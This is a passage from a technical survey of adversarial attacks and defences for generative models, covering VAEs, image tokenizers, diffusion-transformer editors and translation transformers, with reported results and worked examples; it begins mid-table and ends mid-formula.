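| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence and attention make DRAW more resistant. The full DRAW looks almost invulnerable under the latent attack, and although its score falls by half under the output attack, it is still the highest in the table. The 16-step DRAW without attention scores 75 under the latent attack but only 26 under the output attack, no better than the simplest VAE, so most of its apparent robustness came from the choice of attack. The latent attack may be weaker because the gradient vanishes along the long chain of computation that produces a 16-step DRAW's latent code. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues give a further reason to expect weak gradients in any autoencoder.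 An encoder that compresses its input has fewer outputs than inputs, so it must be insensitive to changes in some directions.

The score covers the whole range of distortions, including ones anyone would notice, so two models with the same score could differ greatly when only small perturbations are allowed. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that none of their attacks came close to the target without visibly distorting the input. The full DRAW's higher score is good evidence that it is harder to redirect than the simple VAEs, but it provides little evidence about whether a small perturbation could spoil its output.

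### Hierarchical VAEs

Later attacks used stronger models and did more damage. Kuzina attacked the many-level NVAE using 15 celebrity portraits and three targets for each. The attack matches the target only at the top levels, on the assumption that the lower ones mostly supply details. When it covered the top two levels, the altered portraits were nearly identical to the originals (MS-SSIM 0.97), but their reconstructions were much closer to the target's reconstruction (0.65) than to the original's (0.25). They had the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction. When the attack covered the top eight levels, the reconstruction was slightly closer to the original than to the target, so the attack works better when it concentrates on a few levels.

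Adding levels therefore doesn't protect a VAE on its own. Willetts and colleagues suggest that this is because, in VAEs where each level feeds only the one below, the decoder sees only the bottom level, so an attacker who controls that level controls the picture. They got better results by letting the decoder use all the levels and adding regularization. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) instead gives the top level a fixed summary of the image, computed with a discrete cosine transform. In attacks on the top levels, the resulting model's reconstructions stayed closer to the clean ones than those of VDVAE, another deep hierarchical VAE.

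### PGD, and a correction after encoding

*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* reports attacks with a fixed pixel budget. PGD takes 50 steps to push the encoder's distribution as far as possible from the original, with ten random starts for each of 50 images. The table shows the MS-SSIM between the clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means the attack had no effect. A β-VAE is a VAE that gives extra weight to the KL part of its training loss, and its figures are for the most robust of three weights. Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Color MNIST contains coloured digits.

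| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Fashion MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Fashion MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Color MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Color MNIST, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| VAE with correction | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The plain VAE loses much of its fidelity under PGD. The β-VAE does better on both digit datasets but worse on the clothing dataset.

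The correction in the last row leaves the trained VAE unchanged. After encoding an image, the program moves the latent vector step by step towards values that are plausible under the prior and that decode to something like the received image. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that proposes moves using gradients. The correction works because an attacked image of a kitten still looks like a kitten, so a latent vector that decodes to a payment request matches the image badly and the search moves away from it.

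The correction takes extra computation, up to 1,000 HMC steps in the experiments. On MNIST, it reduced the squared error of clean reconstructions from 579 to 478, but it made the latent vectors less useful to a classifier. On Color MNIST, a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying the digit from clean images fell from 100% to 42%.

The main tests assume that the attacker does not know about the correction. Including it in the PGD objective made the attack much harder, but this result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because gradients tend to be unreliable when computed through a long chain of random steps. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say this defence needs testing against attackers who know fully how it works, and report that GRILL improves on older attacks in such adaptive tests too.

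### A guaranteed floor

A VAE that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable to perturbations that the attack did not find. In *Provably robust deep generative models*, Condessa and Kolter train a VAE, called proVAE, with a guarantee that covers every perturbation within a set limit on pixel changes, including those that PGD would miss. The guarantee applies to the model's log-likelihood, which measures how probable an image is under the model.

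A VAE cannot compute the log-likelihood exactly, so it trains on a lower bound, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Condessa and Kolter compute a second bound below that one. For an image x and every perturbation δ of at most ε per pixel,

floor(x) ≤ ELBO(x + δ) ≤ log p(x + δ)

They find the floor with interval bound propagation, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value of every number through the network. Suppose a unit computes 3a − 2b, and the attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's largest value is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6, and its smallest is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The next layer takes these two limits as its input, and so on through the encoder, the random draw and the decoder. Training then raises the floor instead of the ELBO.

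The intervals are safe but often too wide, because the method treats units as independent even though they depend on the same pixels. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, so the method allows the sum of these two expressions to reach 4. That sum equals 2a, which never exceeds 2. The excess width builds up from layer to layer and makes the floor pessimistic.

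The guarantee also makes the model perform worse on clean images. This table shows average test results, where higher (less negative) numbers are better. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs.

| ε in training | MNIST: clean ELBO | MNIST: floor | CIFAR-10: clean ELBO | CIFAR-10: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | −28.36 | none | −76.13 | none |
| 0.01 | −32.35 | −36.06 | −92.74 | −111.55 |
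| 0.05 | −36.78 | −44.39 | −105.17 | −193.91 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 | −54.49 | −138.55 | −296.52 |

PGD with ε = 0.1 reduced the ordinary VAE's ELBO on a sample of digits from −28.28 to −113.97. The ELBO of the proVAE trained with ε = 0.1 fell only from −41.31 to −50.06. Even training with ε = 0.01 kept the ELBO under attack at −59.08, though it lowered the ELBO on clean digits by about 3 points. Images generated by the more robust models were less sharp on MNIST and little more than blurs on CIFAR-10.

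A floor on the likelihood restricts the decoder's output, because the ELBO includes the squared error between the attacked image and its reconstruction, but it does not guarantee that a 7 will decode as a 7. If the floor is high enough, the decoder cannot return a completely different picture. A low floor, such as −296.52, allows much more error. The floor also limits only how improbable an attacker can make a normal image look, not how probable the attacker can make an abnormal one look, which would matter for a VAE that screens for anomalies.

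### The VAEs inside image generators

Stable Diffusion and similar systems remove noise in the latent space of a VAE. People who want to stop others from editing or imitating their pictures add perturbations that disrupt this process. *CAT* (2025) finds that every protection method it evaluates distorts the encoder's latent code. It counters this by adding an adversarially trained adapter to the encoder.

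*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports small-scale experiments that also point to the encoder as the weak component. When PGD perturbed the latent codes directly, bypassing the encoder, it was much less effective against the denoising network. The denoising network might still fail on the codes that a pixel attack produces, because a small pixel perturbation can change the code by more than the budget of a direct attack allows. The result suggests that the encoder amplifies pixel changes and that a more robust encoder would make pixel attacks much less effective.

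*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) introduces SRL-VAE, a method that further trains a pretrained VAE on PGD-perturbed images so that nearby images receive similar codes. An additional "originality" loss keeps the model close to its original representations, because a diffusion model trained on one set of codes may fail with another.

Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on clean inputs, as proVAE's guarantee did, but *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* reports gains in both robustness and fidelity. Its SRL-VAE reconstructed clean COCO and ImageNet photographs better than the original VAE by most measures, including PSNR and SSIM. When a diffusion transformer generated new images from SRL-VAE's codes, the inception score was 12.87 and the FID 91.27, both slightly better than with the original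 VAE.

The two results are compatible because ProVAE is trained against the worst case that its wide intervals allow, while SRL-VAE is trained only against perturbations that PGD finds and offers no guarantee against others. The reconstruction results are the better evidence that SRL-VAE preserves fidelity. An FID of 91 is very poor, given that 10,000 real ImageNet photographs score about 4, so the generation test shows only that SRL-VAE did not make a weak generator worse. Some of the gain in reconstruction may come from the extra training itself. Comparing SRL-VAE with a VAE trained for just as long on clean images would show how much.

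## Transformer generators under attack

A transformer that edits or generates images usually works on the output of an encoder rather than on pixels. The encoder converts the picture either into entries from a fixed codebook or into the continuous latent codes of a VAE. A pixel attack therefore passes through both the encoder and the transformer, and the encoder alone may cause a bad output. Text transformers pose a different problem, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small fraction.

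### Rounding to the nearest codebook entry

The encoder of a discrete tokenizer computes a feature vector h for each token. The tokenizer then replaces h with the closest codebook entry, q, and the transformer receives only q.

Rounding features to the nearest codebook entry can erase a perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose each feature is a single number and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, so the boundary is at 0.5. Adding 0.39 to a feature of 0.1 has no effect, because the result still rounds to 0. Adding 0.051 to a feature of 0.45 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1, which is about twenty times the size of the perturbation.

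q does not change while h stays on the same side of the boundary, so its derivative with respect to h is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it does not exist. By the chain rule, any loss computed from the tokens also has a zero gradient, however close h is to the boundary. This is a case of what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients.

An attacker can get around the problem by attacking h, the features before rounding, or by using the straight-through estimate, which uses the real tokens in the forward pass but treats rounding as if it returned h unchanged in the backward pass. Suppose the attacker wants the token 1 and minimizes (q − 1)². At h = 0.45, the true gradient is zero, but the straight-through gradient is 2(0 − 1) = −2, so a step against it raises h. The loss stays at 1 until h crosses 0.5 and then drops to 0. With a discrete tokenizer, a flat loss curve is therefore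 weak evidence that an attack has converged.

If an untargeted attack compares the new token with the original one, the straight-through estimate does not help until the token changes, because the gradient is 2(0 − 0) = 0. The attack can instead use the squared distance between the features, (h − 0.45)², which has a usable gradient as soon as h moves from 0.45.

### Attacks on three image tokenizers

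Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attack three tokenizers. TiTok turns an image into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, and FlexTok can vary the number of tokens. The attack looks for a perturbation δ within the pixel budget that maximizes

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

where hᵢ is the feature vector of token i before rounding. It needs the encoder's weights but no labels, and it does not involve the transformer that will use the tokens. The optimizer is APGD, a refined version of PGD, usually with 100 steps.

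Comparing features before rounding worked better than comparing codebook entries. In one test with a budget of 4/255, the first method reduced a classifier's accuracy to 37.6%, compared with 49.0% when the loss used the rounded vectors for both images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss values that APGD uses to select the strongest perturbation. The zero gradient of an unchanged token could also contribute.

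To see how the attack affects generated images, the researchers ran it for 2,500 steps with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, then passed the attacked tokens to each tokenizer's own decoder. TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's were still clearly recognizable. Yet the attack was similarly effective against classifiers built on all three tokenizers. The comparison of reconstructions is only suggestive because it relies on example pictures without scores.

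The number of changed tokens was a poor measure of damage. At 4/255, attacks that failed to fool a classifier built on TiTok changed 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens on average, while successful attacks changed about 127. Presumably many of the new tokens represented much the same content as the old ones.

In a targeted version, the attacker perturbs an image so that its features match those of another picture. With UniTok, the decoded image then visibly resembled the target. A language model that receives UniTok's tokens captioned a perturbed photograph of fruit as a sleeping dog, the subject of the target picture. When the attacker instead optimized for a wrong class label, the label changed but the reconstruction stayed close to the original. A system can therefore misclassify an image that it still reconstructs correctly, so accuracy on later tasks cannot be used to measure the quality of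 generated images.

### What adversarial training recovered

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders of TiTok and UniTok for one pass through ImageNet. At each step, they attacked an image and trained the encoder to return the original encoder's features for the clean image. This requires no labels and leaves the codebook, the decoder and any later model unchanged. The features do not have to match exactly, because rounding removes small differences.

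The table shows average accuracy on three groups of tasks. FuseLIP matches images with text and uses TiTok's tokens. The attacks in the table are stronger than the attack on the features because they also compute gradients through the later model, using a straight-through estimate for the rounding.

| Tokenizer | FuseLIP: clean | FuseLIP: 4/255 | UniTok classifier: clean | UniTok classifier: 4/255 | Questions about images: clean | Questions about images: 4/255 |
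|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% | 0.6% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 6.4% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 74.6% | 27.0% | 82.4% | 36.0% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| Trained at 12/255 | 68.1% | 40.0% | 72.8% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Trained at 16/255 | 63.5% | 40.6% | 66.7% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 38.6% |

Training at 4/255 recovered a third to a half of the original accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by two to four points. Larger training budgets helped up to about 12/255, after which clean accuracy kept falling with little or no gain under attack.

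Testing the defence only with the feature attack used in training would have greatly overstated its robustness. On ImageNet, the UniTok classifier trained at 8/255 correctly classified 58.3% of clean images. Under the feature attack at 4/255, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 61.5%, which suggests that the attack had stopped working. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks on classifiers, reduced its accuracy to 23.6%.

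Adversarial training of the whole classifier protected it better on the task it was trained for, with 79.4% accuracy at 2/255 compared with 64.4% for the label-free method. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the classifier's encoder to two image-retrieval tasks, its clean accuracy was 32% and 15%, while the label-free encoder kept about 60%. They did not measure how much lost reconstruction quality either kind of training restores.

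### Diffusion transformers: the encoder or the transformer?

Many recent image editors use a transformer to remove noise in the latent space of a VAE. In FLUX Kontext, for example, the transformer receives tokens for the written instruction, tokens for the encoded source image, and noisy "canvas" tokens that gradually become the output. Each canvas token attends to all three groups, with attention weights that add up to 1.

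Studies of older diffusion models, which used a convolutional network called a U-Net, mostly attributed their vulnerability to the VAE's encoder. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) used PGD to perturb the latent codes directly, with a budget nearly ten times the usual pixel budget, and the U-Net's noise predictions remained reasonable. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) found that such attacks had little effect on diffusion models that work directly on pixels, without an encoder. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) concluded instead that the denoising process was the most vulnerable part.

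*Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) compares four attacks on two diffusion transformers, FLUX Kontext and FIBO Edit. All four run PGD on the pixels with ε = 12/255, but each uses a different loss. PhotoGuard uses only the VAE's encoder and pulls the image's latent code towards that of a grey image. Diff-PGD maximizes the transformer's denoising error. DeContext reduces attention from the canvas tokens to the source image, while CaD, the paper's own method, increases it.

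The evaluation used 20 portraits and 30 full-body pictures, with 15 edits of each. A vision-language model judged an edit successful if it followed the instruction, preserved the person's identity and unrelated content, and had no major artifacts. The table gives the share of successful edits, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Kontext, portraits | Kontext, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
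|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Diff-PGD (denoising error) | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext (less attention to source) | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| CaD (more attention to source) | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

The encoder attack had almost no effect on edit success, but on full-body pictures in FIBO it reduced the similarity between the original and edited faces, as measured by a face-recognition network, from 0.84 to 0.46. The vision-language model evidently rated as acceptable many faces that the recognition network scored as less similar.

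In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) found the same encoder attack much more effective on a newer editor, FLUX.2. At 12/255, it reduced the success rate from 79% to 18% for edits within a scene, and from 83% to 6% for edits that moved a person into a new scene. The attack was again weak on FIBO, where human raters accepted 73% of edits on one benchmark even at 32/255, compared with 80% without an attack. The results for FLUX Kontext and FLUX.2 may differ because the editors have different weights, or because the two studies used different step sizes, numbers of steps and judges.

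In Grebe and colleagues' study, an attack on attention called VETO blocked more edits than PhotoGuard with a smaller perturbation budget. VETO spreads the attention between the source and canvas tokens as evenly as possible, so that the canvas tokens can no longer draw on particular details. On the benchmark EditBench, it reduced successful edits on FLUX.2 from 70% to 2.3% at 4/255, while PhotoGuard left 20% at 12/255. VETO uses momentum FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM in which each step follows the sign of an accumulated gradient instead of the latest one.

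Their comparison with DeContext is less reliable because they ran both methods for 100 steps, while DeContext's original program runs for 800. On a subset of 30 images with ε = 32/255, the extra steps reduced the success rate under DeContext from 40% to 6.7%. VETO still performs better, since it reached that rate after 100 steps at ε = 4/255, but the 100-step results greatly understate DeContext's effectiveness.

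### Pulling attention in opposite directions

Attacks can disrupt an edit by either reducing or increasing attention to the source, but the resulting failures differ. *DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) presents an attack that reduces this attention, with the aim of making the editor return a realistic picture of somebody else. On FLUX Kontext, with celebrity portraits and a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced face similarity from 0.79 to 0.12. PGD on the denoising error reduced it only to 0.68 and left the face recognizable. CaD increases attention to the source, which makes the editor return a copy of it, often degraded, without the requested change.

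Abdel Magid and colleagues also set the attention weights by hand, without any perturbation. When they removed all attention to the source image, FLUX Kontext still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. When they forced all of the canvas's attention onto the source in the first few transformer blocks, the model reproduced the source, even when it was plain black. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that attention controls whether the model edits or copies.

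It is less clear whether an attack should increase or reduce attention. In one pair of PGD attacks on the same early blocks of FLUX Kontext, edit success was 80.7% when the attack reduced attention and 5.1% when it increased attention. Shen and colleagues likewise found that reducing attention worked poorly in those blocks and much better in later ones. But when Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's loss with one that reduces attention, edit success rose by only 5 percentage points on FLUX.2, compared with 19 on FIBO.

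All these attacks change pixels, so the perturbation passes through the VAE's encoder before it reaches the transformer. A large effect on attention could be partly due to the encoder amplifying small changes. To separate the encoder's effect from the transformer's, an experimenter could attack the latent codes of a diffusion transformer directly, as the U-Net studies did, with a budget equal to the change that a pixel attack causes in those codes. For now, the evidence favours the narrower conclusion that an attack on the source image does more damage if its loss includes the transformer's attention than if it involves only the encoder.

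Some image editors can also be attacked through the vision-language model that interprets the instruction. Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit encode the source image with both this model and a VAE. *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes a perturbation that pushes the vision-language model's internal representations of the picture and the instruction away from their clean values, without using gradients from the diffusion transformer or its VAE. The same protected images reduced an instruction-following score by 80.7% on Step1X-Edit and 71.6% on Qwen-Image-Edit, relative to the strongest competing method on each.

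Ordinary image processing can undo much of this damage, as blurring does for GANs. After JPEG compression, edits to images protected by VETO at 4/255 succeeded on FLUX.2 at 99% of the rate for unprotected images. Averaging the attack over random crops, rotations, resizing and compression reduced that figure to 10%, but only with a much more visible budget of 16/255. *BlurGuard* (2025) makes perturbations more resistant to such processing and reports better protection than its competitors on the diffusion transformers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. When Grebe and colleagues added BlurGuard to VETO at 8/255, it helped greatly against resizing but little against JPEG compression.

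### Gradient attacks on text

FGSM and PGD can move a token's embedding in a damaging direction, but the result usually doesn't match the embedding of any real token. The attacker has to map it back to a real token to produce text.

One method scores every possible replacement with the same straight-line approximation that underlies FGSM. If e is the current embedding, e′ the replacement and g the gradient of the loss, the estimated increase in the loss is

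(e′ − e) · g

Suppose e = (0, 0) and g = (2, −1). A token at (1, 0.2) scores 1.8 and one at (0.3, 1) scores −0.4, so the attacker picks the first. Replacing a word changes the input far more than shifting a pixel by a few levels, so the estimate may be poor, and it makes sense to run the model on several of the highest-scoring candidates.

Another method takes a gradient step and then projects the embedding to the nearest valid token. As with codebook rounding, a step that is too short changes nothing, because the nearest token is still the original one. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) use this method to attack transformers that translate text. Their loss lowers the probability of the correct translation while penalizing changes of meaning and awkward phrasing. They measure similarity of meaning with the embeddings of a separate language model, because the translator's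 embeddings capture it poorly. They report that the attack can severely degrade translations while keeping the altered sentences close in meaning to the originals.

The same approach works for targeted attacks. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) repeats the step and projection until the translation contains a chosen keyword. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) looks for a single word to place between two sentences so that the model leaves the second one out of the translation.

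*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) attacks translation models by giving each token position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjusting the probabilities using gradients, and sampling complete sentences from them. It reports significantly worse translations from several models.

In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) question how serious the threat is. They attacked two translation models, Marian and mBART, and compared the change in the source sentence with the change in its translation. A successful attack should change the translation much more than the source. In one example, a gradient attack corrupted both, replacing "gallon" in the source with the nonsense word "ormoneon" and producing a Russian translation that referred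 to a hormone.

The gradient attack reduced the similarity of the translations by 0.11 more than that of the sources, as measured by BLEU, a score based on matching words and phrases. The excess was practically zero on two measures of meaning. Burnyshev and colleagues conclude that these models are only slightly vulnerable. But crude typing errors, such as swapped letters, produced a larger BLEU excess of 0.20. A gradient attack may be weak if random changes outperform it, so these results don't establish that the models are robust. The typing errors were also obvious, and some scrambled almost every word.

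Attacks on summarization models provide little evidence about FGSM or PGD. *Adversarial machine learning in generative models* (2025) paraphrases important sentences to make a model produce a wrong summary. For image captioning, it uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for damaging pixel changes. Standard PGD can also be applied to captioning because the input is an image, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' fruit photograph shows.

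### How far an early wrong token spreads

A transformer that writes one token at a time computes the probability of a translation Y of a source X as

p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | y₁, X) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) · …

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so one wrong token can lead to more.

This could make text generators unusually fragile, but the attacks above do not measure it. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' loss is calculated as if the model had produced all the earlier tokens correctly, so it does not account for one error causing others. If an attack changes the third token of a 20-token translation, and each of the 17 later tokens has a 30% chance of being wrong as a result, the expected number of wrong tokens is 1 + 17 × 0.3 = 6.1, though the attack directly caused only one.

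In translation, the source sentence can limit how far an error spreads because the model uses it at every step. Burnyshev and colleagues' finding that translations changed roughly in proportion to their inputs is also evidence against frequent runaway errors in translation. A direct test would force one wrong token into an otherwise unattacked output, let the model continue, and compare the rest with the original. If the model picks tokens at random, both runs should use the same random draws. Stories and open-ended answers have no source sentence, so results for translation may not apply to them.

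### Does attention make a model robust?

Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, so it may dilute a change to a few of them. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and an attacker changes the content of one, the average moves by only a hundredth of that change. This may help with text, where the attacker may be able to replace only a few words. It should help much less with images, because a pixel attack perturbs every token at once.

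The weights themselves can also change. A model computes them from products of two vectors, a query and a key, and then applies an exponential function. Take a query q and two tokens whose keys and values are s and −s. The output of attention is

s · (e^(qs) − e^(−qs)) / (e^(qs) + e^(−qs))

Near q = 0, the output is approximately s²q. If s = 1, raising q from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.01. If s = 10, the same change in q moves the output by almost 1. Sensitivity grows with the square of s, so no single limit applies to all inputs. The attention formula alone therefore does not guarantee robustness. This example does not prove that trained models are fragile, because they usually normalize the vectors inside the network, which keeps s within bounds.

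Most of the evidence that transformers are robust comes from image classifiers. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) attacked six classifiers using ten steps of PGD with ε = 4/255, then tested each perturbed image on the other five. They scored each classifier's susceptibility to these transferred attacks on a scale that runs up to about 1. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the vision transformer ViT scored 0.30, compared with an average of 0.96 for two convolutional networks.

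The attacks were transferred rather than white-box, so ViT's resistance, like that of the face editor AttGAN, may mean only that it differs from the models used to compute the perturbations. The gap between the classifiers also depends on the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues chose 4/255 because many of the models misclassified every transferred image at 8/255.

Training may explain part of ViT's advantage. DeiT, another of the classifiers, is also a transformer without convolutions and has the same number of parameters as ViT, but it learned partly by imitating a convolutional network. Li and colleagues place it in a group whose average score was 0.60, midway between ViT and the convolutional networks. If DeiT's own score is close to that average, the different training method accounts for much of ViT's advantage. A fair comparison would train transformers and convolutional networks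 on the same data with the same method, then attack each model using its own gradients.

The tokenizer experiments supply part of that white-box evidence. TiTok and UniTok both use vision transformers as encoders, and both were still vulnerable. At a budget of only 2/255, AutoAttack reduced the UniTok classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to zero. Attention did improve the resistance of DRAW, a VAE, but its mechanism selects a window of the image, which is a different operation from transformer attention. The most damaging attacks on diffusion transformers manipulate attention directly.

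## Whether random sampling protects a VAE

The argument that random sampling protects a VAE is simple. If a perturbation moves the mean μ of a latent entry by less than σ, the usual scatter of the random draws around it, the decoder receives much the same vectors as before and should return much the same picture. This depends on four premises:

1. The model draws at random when people use it, and not only during training.
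2. The noise is large compared with the shift that the attacker causes.
3. The attacker cannot average the noise away.
4. Training with noise makes the encoder and decoder smoother.

### Whether the model samples in use

Random sampling cannot protect a VAE that passes the mean μ directly to the decoder, as Kos and colleagues did in their main attacks. When they decoded some attacked images using one random draw and using 50, the attack generally still worked. They show examples but report no success rate, so sampling may have stopped a few attacks.

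Tabacof and colleagues sampled 100 random reconstructions of each attacked image, averaged their measurements over them, and ran a similar attack on deterministic autoencoders. The VAEs were only slightly more resistant. This difference may not come from sampling, because the attack on the VAEs minimized the KL divergence between latent distributions, while the attack on the deterministic models minimized the Euclidean distance between latent vectors. A cleaner test would attack a single trained VAE twice, once using the latent mean μ and once using random draws.

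### How large the noise is compared with the shift

Suppose an attack moves one latent entry's mean by 1 and leaves σ unchanged. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked distributions is then 1/(2σ²). The table also shows their overlap, which is the area under both bell curves. Its last measure assumes that clean and attacked images are equally likely, and gives how often someone who knew both curves could correctly identify from one draw whether the image had been attacked.

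| σ | KL divergence | Overlap | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.00006% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 69% |

With σ = 0.1, the decoder almost never receives a value that the clean image could have produced, whereas with σ = 1 it often receives one.

However, an attack can move many latent entries at once. The VAE-GAN that Kos and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 50. If an attack moves each of them by 1, the KL divergence adds up to 25 and the overlap falls to 0.04%, even with σ = 1. The shift and the noise vector both have a length of about 7, but the noise scatters in every direction, so its standard deviation along the direction of the shift is still only 1.

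Larger noise also reduces the information that reaches the decoder. An entry with σ = 1 and the same mean for every image matches the prior exactly and carries no information about the image. The entries that do carry information must differ enough between images for the decoder to distinguish them, and an attacker can use those same differences. In a fully successful latent attack, the encoder returns the same μ and σ for the altered image as for the target, so the decoder receives samples from the target's distribution regardless of how large the noise is.

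An attacker might also change σ, but this seems to matter less. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, attacked VAEs trained on three datasets, letting the perturbation affect only μ, only σ, or both, and found that most of the damage came from changing μ.

### Whether the attacker can average the noise away

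A white-box attacker knows how the model draws its noise but not which values it will draw next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore looks for a perturbation that does the most damage on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw the noise K times, compute a gradient for each draw, and use

ĝ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

If the draws are independent and each gradient entry has standard deviation s, the sum over K draws has variance Ks². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves s²/K. The standard deviation of the average is therefore s/√K, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

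FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose an entry's true value is 1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 5. A single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 25 draws does 84% of the time, and the average of 100 draws does 98% of the time. Even without EOT, PGD averages out some of the noise, because it makes fresh draws at every step and wrong moves partly cancel.

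EOT takes fairly little extra compute against a VAE, because the noise enters after the encoder. The attacker can run the encoder once, decode K draws, average their gradients with respect to μ and σ, and pass the result back through the encoder once. A latent attack does not need EOT. The loss that Tabacof and colleagues used against VAEs is the KL divergence between two Gaussians, which has an exact formula in terms of μ and σ and so requires no random draws.

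How many draws an attacker needs varies widely among randomized classifiers, where most of the evidence comes from:

- *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD.
- *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten draws per step and found no significant gain from more.
- *DRIFT* (2025) found that going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy under attack by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 at 8/255. At the larger budget, the step from 10 to 20 draws alone cost more than 6 points, so even 20 may have been too few.

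An experimenter should therefore keep raising K until the damage levels off.

Averaging does not always remove the whole effect of randomness. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, study classifiers that clean their input with a diffusion model. One such defence had 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in its original test, 46.84% in a later test with EOT and full gradients, and 16.8% in another that controlled for the randomness. Liu and Wei attribute the remaining gap to random draws that send the attack in a poor direction. They found that the diffusion model's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned image as small changes to the input did.

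They also found protection that does not depend on keeping the random draws secret. With the noise fixed, the diffusion model shrank a cluster of slightly different inputs from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh noise each time, copies of the same image spread to a radius of 3.28.

A VAE probably gains much less from keeping its random draws secret. Its training penalizes draws that decode to a different picture, so a perturbation that works for one draw will tend to work for the others, as in Kos and colleagues' examples. An experimenter could measure the gain by computing an attack for one known draw, decoding the attacked image with fresh draws, and recording how much the damage falls.

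### Whether noise in training makes the model smoother

Willetts and colleagues explain the benefit of noise by considering an autoencoder with almost none. Its training doesn't prevent it from storing very different pictures at neighbouring latent vectors, like entries in a lookup table, so a tiny shift in the latent vector can replace one picture with another. With noise, the same image produces a slightly different latent vector each time, and the decoder has to return the same picture for all of them. Similar latent vectors come to represent similar images, which leaves fewer gaps for an attacker to exploit.

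This smoothness would still protect the model if a program later skipped the random draw. But Willetts and colleagues also point out that attacks succeed against standard VAEs, which suggests that ordinary training does not make them smooth enough.

Camuto and colleagues turn this into a theory. Their starting point is the reconstruction decoded from μ for the clean image. They call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if its random reconstruction of the altered image is more likely than not to lie within a distance r of that picture. The robustness margin R is the largest Euclidean length for which the model is r-robust to every perturbation of that length or less. Their main result is approximately

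R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

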